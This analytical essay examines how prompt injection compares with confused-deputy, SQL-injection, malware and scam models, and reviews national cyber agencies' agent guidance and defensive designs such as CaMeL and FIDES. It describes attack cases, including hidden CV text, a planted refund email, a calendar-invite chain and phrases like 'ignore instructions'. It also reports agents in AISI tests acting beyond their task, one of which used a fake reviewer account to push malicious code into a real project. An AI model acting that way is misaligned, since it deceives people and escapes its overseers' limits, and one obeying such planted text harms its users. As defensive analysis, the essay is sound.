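David C's example of a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview fits his own comparison poorly. (Willison noted in July 2026 that people were already putting white-on-white text in job applications.) Suppose the software only reads each CV and writes a score from 1 to 10 beside the candidate's name. The hidden text raises one candidate's score from 4 to 9. The software was allowed to read that CV and to write a 9 there, as it would have for an excellent candidate.

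Whether the CV example is a confused-deputy problem depends on the definition. David C broadly defines a confused deputy as a system that an attacker can coerce into performing "a function that benefits the attacker". He adds that the function is "typically" a privileged request on behalf of someone with less privilege. The example fits the broad part. It also meets Rajani and colleagues' formal definition, because the candidate changed the score, which they had no right to write directly. But an honest CV also changes the score, as it should. Rajani and colleagues require the programmer to exempt such legitimate influence, and the definition then no longer separates the honest CV from the dishonest one.

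David C uses the CV to illustrate the mixing of data and instructions before he turns to deputies, and it fits the first idea better than the second. Taking tools away from the scoring software wouldn't help, because all it does is write scores. The recruiter could give it only the text a person would see on the printed page, which would remove hidden text but not visible flattery. Or a person could read the CVs before anyone gets an interview or a rejection, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

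Slanted summaries raise the same difficulty. A company might plant a sentence in its annual report that leads an investor's summarising tool to leave out a lawsuit. The tool does nothing except show the investor a summary. If the investor then buys shares, they are using their own authority to spend the money, but on bad information. Calling the investor the confused deputy would extend the term to anyone who has believed a false report.

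### Harm without a planted instruction

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom David C thanks in his post, described an attack on Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 with its automatic check switched on. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that looked harmless. The code loaded a file from the archive instead of a standard component, and the attacker's program started. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time.

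Willison (2026) first discussed Rehberger's result as prompt injection. Three days later he agreed with a reader that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and he renamed it a "confused environment attack". The result therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failed attempts in Anthropic's commissioned test, which covered indirect prompt injection. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have helped, since the agent had no planted instruction to ignore.

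The deputy comparison fits this attack better than the injection comparison does. The agent ran code with its user's permissions, and that code then ran a file supplied by an attacker who had no permissions on the computer. The attack resembles Hardy's story even in its details, because in both a name led to a file that the deputy's programmers hadn't intended. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach, limits the damage in either case.

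An agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in its cyber security tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. It believes no real-world harm resulted.

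These agents exceeded their instructions, but they were not confused deputies, because nobody with less authority had steered them into acting on their behalf. Willison separates such cases from prompt injection and worries more about prompt injection, though restricting an agent's network access helps with both. One of the agents also planned to plant a prompt injection for other people's coding agents, which would have made it the attacker in a separate confused-deputy problem.

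OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a model in training had written new instructions into its own summary of its work, which described it as free from the roles that bind other chatbots. Willison calls this a self-generated prompt injection. Neither SQL injection nor the confused deputy describes the case well, because the text had no outside author whose authority could be compared with the model's. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and observed such cases extremely rarely.

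### Telephone tones

Schneier and *StruQ* both compare prompt injection with the payphone whistle. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Schneier recounts how AT&T changed its signalling tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret. These changes did not end this class of attack, and a separate channel for commands arrived only in the 1980s, with the Signaling System 7 (SS7) standard. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), makes the same comparison. It also tells of an actor who slipped a wedding vow into a colleague's script, which raised the question of whether speaking the vow on set had bound the colleague to it.

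Like the SQL comparison, this one attributes the flaw to mixing commands with data and implies that separating them would fix it. Schneier acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since callers' speech never needed to control the telephone switch, whereas a language model is useful because what it reads changes what it does. He still expects a researcher to separate the data and command paths "someday".

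The comparison also leaves out the question of who may send commands, which a separate channel doesn't settle. SS7's separate channel stopped callers from whistling commands, but SS7 networks accepted commands from other connected operators with little checking, and criminals later exploited this to intercept text messages.

### Malware

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, object to the SQL comparison for a different reason from David C's. They think it understates the damage. They propose the word "promptware" for injected prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

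1. The prompt enters the model's input.
2. It gets past the model's safety training.
3. It finds out what data and tools the application has.
4. It stores itself in a memory or database so that it survives the session.
5. It fetches new commands from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other applications or people.
7. It does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or money.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* counts at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages among 36 studies and incidents, though its introduction gives the figure as 15. One began with a Google Calendar invitation. The planted text stayed in the victim's workspace and got Google's assistant to open the video program Zoom, which streamed video of the user, who had only asked about upcoming meetings. A shorter essay with the same title (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) advises defenders to assume that the malicious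 prompt will get in and to stop the attack at a later stage.

The malware comparison highlights persistence and spread, which are easy to miss when thinking only of a deputy misusing a single request. Refusing one tool call doesn't clean up a worm that has copied itself from mailbox to mailbox. The attack on the shop, however, needs only an entry and a payment. Brodt and colleagues allow for such short attacks, saying that entry alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway.

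Their use of "privilege" can also mislead. In their second stage, privilege escalation, the model begins to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In the confused-deputy sense, privilege means permission to use a resource, and the shop's assistant had permission to pay refunds from the start.

Their contrast with SQL injection isn't entirely fair either. They describe SQL injection's damage as confined to the database, but David C notes that it can let an attacker run code on the database server. They also say that people who accept the SQL comparison expect accurate enough classifiers to solve prompt injection. Those people have misunderstood the fix for SQL injection as well, because parameterised queries don't classify anything.

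### Scams and social engineering

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection with deceiving people. *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI", and the post on Atlas says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the fullest account, with an example much like the shop. A customer service worker can give refunds, and the employer has to trust the worker to give them for good reasons, but customers may lie or make threats. The employer expects some of the lies to work, so it uses software to limit how much the worker can refund.

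The comparison explains why filters do badly against the planted notice. To catch it, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, listed tasks for the recipient, and claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to look up and submit an employee's details. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails.

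The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix, so equating the two shifts responsibility onto users. The criticism is partly fair, because the Atlas post does ask users to word their requests carefully and review confirmations. But the later post puts the limits in the surrounding system, where the developer is responsible for them. OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in making their failures seem familiar, but its refund limit would protect the shop whatever the attack is called.

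The comparison with people also has limits. No clerk would pay a refund because of a string of gibberish, but such strings still worked on Meta SecAlign in nearly half of cases. According to the essay on Schneier's blog, restaurant workers have instincts, training and a habit of stopping when something feels wrong. A worker who is unsure can ask the boss, whereas a model tends to decide without asking. People can be fooled too, and the essay describes a caller who claimed to be a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But one trick rarely works on every clerk, while an email that fools one shop's AI assistant may fool all the others that use the same model.

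In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson of the security firm Exabeam compares agents to insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. He recommends containing and monitoring agents as a company would its staff. The comparison fits the agents in AISI's tests, which overstepped their task without an outsider steering them. It fits the refund email less well, because there a stranger starts the harm, and the shop needs to know what that stranger was entitled to ask for.

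## What national cyber agencies advise

David C's confused-deputy comparison is part of a growing body of official advice on language models and agents. The agencies agree on many points, especially on giving agents as little access as possible. They differ on how much to expect from filters and which tasks to give agents at all, and they don't all mean the same thing by "confused deputy".

### The documents and their status

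The NCSC published two posts on the subject on 30 August 2023, nearly a year after Willison named the attack. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, addressed companies connecting language models to their services. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, by Martin R, covered prompt injection alongside other attacks on machine learning. David C's post on SQL injection followed in December 2025.

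The longest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance that the directorate wrote with two US agencies (CISA and the National Security Agency), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the NCSCs of New Zealand and the UK. The directorate first published it on 1 May 2026. Two weeks later the UK's NCSC summarised it in a blog post, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which the website New Business reprinted.

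On 20 August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice on autonomous agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency is preparing formal guidance to replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the interim measures in more detail. The formal guidance doesn't seem to have appeared yet. In September the NCSC published another post on agents, about using them to defend networks, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Smaller agencies, including the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, have also issued advice.

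| Issuer | Date | How the issuer describes the flaw | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC (David C) | 30 August 2023 | Models may be inherently unable to tell instructions from data | Design for the worst the application could do with its permissions |
| UK NCSC (Martin R) | 30 August 2023 | A user's input makes the model behave in unintended ways | Fixed rules around the model; care in high-risk systems |
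| UK NCSC (David C) | 8 December 2025 | Attackers exploit an "inherently confusable deputy" | Awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, monitoring |
| Australian Signals Directorate with US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies | 1 May 2026 | Agents inherit prompt injection from language models; an agent with too many privileges can become a confused deputy | Least privilege, checks at each invocation, human approval, input sanitisation and injection filters, low-risk tasks only |
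| UK NCSC, summary of the joint guidance | 15 May 2026 | Agents inherit jailbreaking and prompt injection | Least privilege, narrow scope, short-lived credentials, named people in charge |
| UK NCSC, interim advice (as Turner describes it) | 20 August 2026 | Agents may act in unintended ways and get past their controls | Limited autonomy, sandboxes, separate identities, oversight, a way to halt agents |
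| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Undated | Prompt injection attempts often contain recognisable requests | Narrow tasks, staff training, human approval |

Formal standards support some of this advice. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification (TS 104 223) and, under the same title, as a European Standard (EN 304 223). A European Standard carries more weight because national standards bodies vote on it. David C aligned his measures of December 2025 with the specification, and by May 2026 the NCSC was referring readers to the European Standard. The requirements apply to AI systems in general, including agents.

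The confused-deputy idea is not widely used. David C and the joint guidance use it, but the NCSC's May summary mentions only prompt injection. NIST also used the term "prompt injection" in its January 2024 taxonomy. The German and French cyber security agencies, BSI and ANSSI, instead based their joint design principles for language-model systems on zero trust. Under zero trust, a system checks every request and does not trust a request more because it came from inside the organisation's own network.

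### From the 2023 posts to four groups of measures

David C's 2023 post already contained much of his later argument. He reported research suggesting that a language model inherently cannot distinguish an instruction from the data that comes with it, and he thought prompt injection might be an inherent problem of the technology. He mentioned SQL injection only as a contrast, since specialists understand that flaw and know how to fix it.

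His example was a bank whose customers can ask an assistant about their finances or give it instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with a prompt injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant goes through the transactions, reads the hidden text and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

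David C advised companies to arrange the system and its data so that the company could accept the worst outcome the system's permissions allow. At the bank, this could mean an assistant that reads transactions but can't make payments. An injection could still make the assistant give a false answer, and could leak the customer's financial data if the assistant had any way to send data out, but it couldn't move money. He compared language models to beta software, which a company might not yet trust with its customers' transactions.

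Martin R defined prompt injection as something a user does, which leaves out attackers who are not the user, such as the other party to the bank transfer. One of his examples was MathGPT, which turned plain-English questions into code for calculations. A security researcher found that it evaluated users' text as code, and used this to get into the system that hosted the model and extract a secret key. The comparison with code injection holds for this attack because the tool ran text that an outsider had influenced. Running the code in isolation, without access to the key, would have protected the key whatever the model wrote.

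Martin R saw no failsafe remedy for prompt injection. He proposed putting a rules-based system on top of the model to stop the model from taking damaging actions, even when prompted to. The NCSC was therefore recommending controls outside the model more than two years before it published the confused-deputy comparison.

By December 2025 David C had expanded the advice into four groups of measures:

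- Developers need to know that the attack exists, and some courses on building AI systems still omit it. Security teams and the managers who own the risk need to know that no product will remove it.
- Designers should use deterministic controls to limit what the system can do, and not only try to keep hostile text away from the model.
- Developers can make attacks harder, for example by putting outside text inside XML tags or using Microsoft's methods of marking it.
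- Operators should log enough to recognise an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls.

The last group depends on attackers needing several tries, as David C expects, so that a series of failed tool calls may give one away early. This should work against a stranger who experiments on the shop's live mailbox. Someone who has practised on a copy may succeed with the first email, and the resulting refund call won't fail or look odd. The shop can then use the logs to work out how it lost the money. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expressed a similar reservation in August 2026, after several models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. He wanted strong safeguards and real-time oversight, because detection after an incident would not be enough alone.

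### The procurement agent and the firewall logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "confused deputy" in a narrower sense than David C. They sort the risks of agents into five kinds (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) and place the confused deputy under privilege.

In their scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get contracts changed and payments approved. The audit logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

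The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. An organisation can correct all of these, so the deputy's vulnerability comes from how it was set up. Nothing in the scenario depends on how a language model processes text. But correcting these mistakes would only reduce the problem, because a procurement agent, like Hardy's compiler, needs some authority to do its job.

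The scenario also combines two different attacks. The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges through the compromised tool. An attacker who can use the agent's credentials directly has stolen its identity and doesn't need to persuade it of anything. The carefully worded requests are a confused-deputy attack, because they persuade the agent to use its own privileges for the attacker. The difference matters for defence because an organisation can revoke stolen credentials, but revoking a deputy's credentials also stops its legitimate work.

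Another of their scenarios is closer to Hardy's story, although they list it under behaviour and don't call it a confused deputy. An agent installs software patches on an organisation's devices and can write almost anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic and might expose what the insider has been doing. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both jobs because its own permissions cover them.

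The insider gave the agent an instruction through the ordinary channel, not through planted text, so separating instructions from data would not help. The system does not check whether the insider is allowed to delete logs.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend measures that would prevent the deletion. They advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. They also want software to verify the caller's identity against groups of users or agents, but this would help only if "the caller" means the insider, because the agent has permission to write to the disk and would pass the check.

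### Filters and sanitised input

The agencies treat prompt injection separately from the confused deputy, as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. Their example is a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. This is also a confused-deputy attack, since the agent can install software on the organisation's computers and the sender can't, but the agencies don't make the connection. They also don't rank prompt injection as the most persistent threat to agents or the hardest to fix, though some summaries of the guidance claim they do.

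The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend thoroughly validating and sanitising an agent's input, and using prompt injection filters and "semantic analysis" to detect malicious instructions. Five months earlier, NCSC technical director David C had warned developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases. The NCSC helped write the joint guidance, so it seems to have contradicted him.

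The agencies and David C disagree less than they seem to. The agencies claim only that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" common risks, and they tell organisations not to rely on any single mechanism. A filter that analyses meaning also does more than match a list of phrases. David C accepts products that reduce the risk but warns buyers about those that claim to stop it.

Even so, a developer who reads only the joint guidance won't see his warning. The agencies list filters beside strict limits on access without explaining that only filters depend on recognising the attack. Trained detectors usually failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively, so "semantic analysis" is not very reassuring. Sanitising can remove forged role markers or hidden text, but not a false statement about a refund. The agencies also ask developers to "validate context" so that the system interprets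 intent correctly before it acts, but they don't say how.

Two of their other recommendations are in tension. They advise developers to arrange the prompt in a clear instruction hierarchy, similar to OpenAI's ranking of sources, and to retrieve relevant documents and add them to the prompt so that the model is less likely to invent facts. Retrieval may well help with that, but it also brings outside text into the prompt. EchoLeak's email reached Copilot this way. Where the task allows it, a developer who follows the advice should restrict retrieval to documents that outsiders can't write or alter.

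The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre comes closer to what David C warned against when it encourages staff to recognise requests such as "ignore instructions" or "enter debug mode" as signs of prompt injection. This takes little effort and will expose clumsy attacks. But staff may never see the text that an agent reads, and many of the texts that got past AgentDojo's defences sounded like routine office work. The centre's advice to train people to treat the assistant's output as untrusted, and to require explicit approval before an agent sends an external email or deletes data, would help more.

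### Identity checks and zero trust

Much of the joint guidance is about verifying which agent is making a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, to prove that identity again before every privileged call, and to receive the credentials required for high-impact actions only when it needs them. They also want a central "policy decision point" to verify identity and permission for each request. The agencies tell organisations to align these controls with zero trust principles and cite NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*.

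Their scenario for this advice resembles the shop example. An agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a check on each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

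Checking permissions at each invocation prevents the agent from acting on an outdated "allow" decision. Strong identities stop an attacker from impersonating an agent. Neither measure stops the planted refund notice, because the request does come from the shop's assistant, whose permission to pay refunds is current.

Zero trust helps against a confused deputy only if the decision to allow an action depends on more than the agent's identity, such as which customer the agent is serving and which account it wants to pay. The guidance partly covers this. The agencies warn that a calendar agent should not see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. They also write that agents should consider how far to trust each data source when they make decisions. This second recommendation leaves the judgement to the agent, but ordinary software would be better suited to making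 it because the attacker is trying to influence the agent's model.

Identity also affects what an investigator can find. In the procurement scenario, the logs looked legitimate because they recorded a trusted agent's actions under its own name. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. With that record, the shop could trace a refund to the email that prompted it, or at least to the emails the assistant had already read.

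### The interim advice of August 2026

The NCSC wrote its interim advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. The advice is mainly about agents that go beyond their task, whether or not an attacker is involved, so it overlaps only partly with the problem of prompt injection.

According to Turner, the NCSC asks organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and to document the "red lines" it must not cross. The agent's instructions should state what it may do and when it must stop and ask. Developers may have to repeat critical instructions during a long task, because an agent can lose them when it condenses its earlier work to save space. The NCSC warns against relying solely on prompts or on the safeguards built into models. Organisations may need to supplement those safeguards with classifiers or deterministic checks.

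The advice relies heavily on sandboxing. The NCSC wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times, and it describes four levels of network restriction. The loosest allows unrestricted access, and the strictest allows no external connection, so the model runs locally. Where possible, the sandbox should allow only connections on an approved list. An attacker can still exploit a service on that list, as with the permitted Microsoft service in EchoLeak. The NCSC addresses this risk only in general terms, by telling organisations to consider services that an agent can reach indirectly. A sandbox helps the shop less, because its assistant must be able to reach the payment service to do its job.

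The NCSC also suggests keeping credentials from the agent. A proxy, meaning a program between the agent and the services it uses, can add them to each outgoing request. An attacker then can't trick the agent into revealing the credentials, but can still trick it into sending requests that use them, much as a forged request uses a browser's cookie. Some other check has to prevent this misuse.

The NCSC describes three degrees of oversight. People can approve actions before they happen, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to run without review. Watching suits a long task that somebody can interrupt, but not refunds, where the money may be gone before anyone reacts. The NCSC noted in the May summary that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review.

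The NCSC insists that operators must always be able to halt an agent at once by stopping the program, restricting its network access and cutting its connection to the model. In the case of the planted refund notice, a halt would come too late to stop the first payment but could prevent later ones. The NCSC also suggests starting experiments in office hours, when more people are there to watch, and encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify. Identifiable traffic would help website owners find out whose agent was probing their site, though it would not protect the shop.

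### Which tasks an agent should have

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in their joint guidance that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the shop's assistant, which handles customers' personal data and pays out money. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they could reduce or drop a repetitive process before automating it.

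Other parts of the guidance are more permissive. The agencies recommend that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. An agent restricted to low-risk work would never need such rules. They also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The likeliest explanation is that they mean low-risk tasks as a starting point, and in their conclusion they do tie the need for caution to the immaturity of current practices and standards. (Approval by several agents adds little, in any case, if they all use the same model and read the same email.)

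David C instead asks whether the system's security can tolerate the risk that remains after every safeguard. If it can't, he writes, the task may not be a good use of a language model. The shop could pass this test with a low cap on refunds, if it is willing to lose that amount occasionally. A hospital's assistant that could change prescriptions might fail it even with a very low error rate, because a single successful injection could kill a patient. His test is more useful to someone designing a system, but it requires an estimate of how bad the worst case could be. The joint guidance's rule is simpler to apply and makes exceptions harder to justify.

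In its May summary, the NCSC added its own condition that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation "cannot understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in New Business). The NCSC acknowledges in the same post that the workings of advanced models are notoriously difficult to interpret, so a strict reading of "understand" would exclude nearly every agent. Containing an agent is a more practical requirement. The NCSC also wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it.

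All these rules depend on someone being able to tell a low-risk task from a dangerous one. Copilot's task of answering employees' questions sounds harmless, but EchoLeak used Copilot to extract company data. Testing may not reveal the danger either. The agencies behind the joint guidance acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This weakens their advice to give an agent more autonomy when evaluations go well.

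The NCSC faced the same difficulty with agents that defend networks. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, introduced a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest actions first, often those in which the agent only advises a person. According to ITPro, he also called for more research into how to prove deterministically that "low risk" actions really are low risk, for example by establishing every network call a system could make.

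## Limiting an agent's authority by the text it has read

The agencies want agents to have as little access as possible, but the access that is safe for the shop's assistant changes as it works. While it reads the shop's own refund policy, having permission to pay refunds poses little danger. Once it opens a stranger's email, the stranger may be able to use that permission. David C quotes a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop "to that of the party".

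### The rule applied to the mailbox

Under this rule, the assistant starts each session with all the permissions the shop gave it. After it reads a customer's email, it can do only what that customer could have done without it. Customers can see their own orders and ask for refunds, so the assistant can still look up the sender's orders, if other software has verified who the sender is, and file a refund request for a clerk. It can no longer pay a refund or open anyone else's orders. If it reads emails from two customers in one session, it should keep only the permissions that both have, which leaves very little. The planted refund notice fails because its sender never had permission to pay refunds.

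If ordinary software enforces the rule, it prevents confused-deputy attacks as Rajani and colleagues defined them, because an attacker can't use the assistant to change anything they couldn't have changed directly. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. But the customer with the broken lamp has no permission to pay refunds either, so the assistant can't pay hers and she has to wait for the clerk. The rule therefore stops the assistant from doing the job the shop bought it for, which was to read customers' emails and pay refunds. David C accepts this kind of loss, and advises against giving privileged tools to a model that processes emails from random outsiders.

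### At most two of three properties

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* gives a less strict warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one stops the theft. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot relied on all three.

Willison pointed out in 2023 that an agent with no tool for sending data can still leak private data by showing its user a link with the data encoded in the address. An image is worse because the user's software contacts the image's address as soon as it displays the answer, without waiting for a click.

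The planted refund notice steals money and needs no private data, so the trifecta doesn't quite describe it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning and covers harmful actions as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
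- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process emails only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer can also restrict C by letting it send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two options don't suit the shop, because its agent has to read messages from customers and see their orders. A clerk would therefore have to confirm every refund, much as under the stricter rule.

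Meta allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to the company's internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web may still be in the model's input.

The Rule of Two is quick to apply, but an agent that follows it can still do harm. Meta's example of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. A planted instruction could make it submit something its user never intended. Meta acknowledges that the agent's answers may still contain misinformation and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

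### Two models and a controller

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the agent into parts with different permissions. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes values between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work like this:

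1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names a variable to hold it, $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

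An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act on it. Willison allows one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model only has to choose from fixed categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A summary altered by an injection can also trick the user, for instance by asking them to paste encoded private data into a website to get a funny picture.

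### Six patterns, and a mailbox built on one

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include the two-model design among the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, so they ask what narrower agents can do. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

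| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, and a later step combines the answers |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles outside text only through named variables |
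| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the model's input once the model has turned it into, say, a database query |

The map-reduce pattern suits the shop best. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. For the shop, the software starts a fresh model without tools for each email. The model must return a yes or no on whether the customer reports a damaged item, and a digits-only order number. The software rejects any other output. A second program, with no language model, looks up the order, checks that it belongs to the sender and refunds the card used to pay for it.

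The planted notice can still get the model to answer "yes", but the output has no field for an account number, so the stranger's account number can't be passed on. Anyone could have got the same "yes" by writing a false complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same with a forged invoice. One email also can't affect how the assistant treats another, because each model reads only one.

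The shop has built a refund form that customers fill in by writing prose. The form has no field for a customer who wants half the money back and a replacement lampshade, so her email goes to a clerk.

Plan-then-execute is more flexible and protects less. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a step, but it can change what the email says. Even a short list of permitted tools may be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an attacker could get an assistant to move sensitive files to a public network drive, even if the assistant had committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files.

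### How CaMeL tracks the source of each value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a flaw in Willison's two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. A line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user intended, but sends the document to the attacker.

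Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
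2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from outside text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which must answer in a set format such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tags on the values in the call. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system can block it or ask the user.

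CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but a capability in Hardy's sense gives its holder the right to use a resource. CaMeL's tags describe a piece of data, and a policy uses them to determine what is allowed. An attacker can't forge either kind, because ordinary software keeps both where the attacker can't change them.

In the shop, the standing instruction to refund customers who report broken goods takes the place of the user's request. The privileged model might turn it into this plan:

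```
email = get_next_email()
claim = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Order number? Item broken? Account to pay?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.broken:
    pay_refund(order.number, order.total, claim.account)
```

The planted notice fools the quarantined model, which reports a broken item and the stranger's account number. The interpreter tags the account number as coming from the email. The refund policy accepts account numbers only from the shop's payment records, so the interpreter blocks the call.

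This plan would also fail for honest customers, because it takes their account numbers from their emails too. A better plan would refund the card in the order record. But the email still supplies the order number and determines whether the "if" condition is met, and a strict policy would count both as untrusted influence on the refund. To issue any refunds, the shop has to let an email affect whether a refund happens but not where the money goes. Rajani and colleagues needed the same kind of exemption for their billing file.

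The design can also improve privacy. Extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never sees the emails.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program first. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Text derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are those who may read both:

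```
readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. Under the first, an agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or the values in the call. Under the second, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular values, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

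After an ordinary agent under these policies reads one untrusted email, all its later choices count as untrusted, and it loses its consequential tools, much as it would under the rule David C quotes. To avoid this, when a result would lower the label of the planning model's input, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

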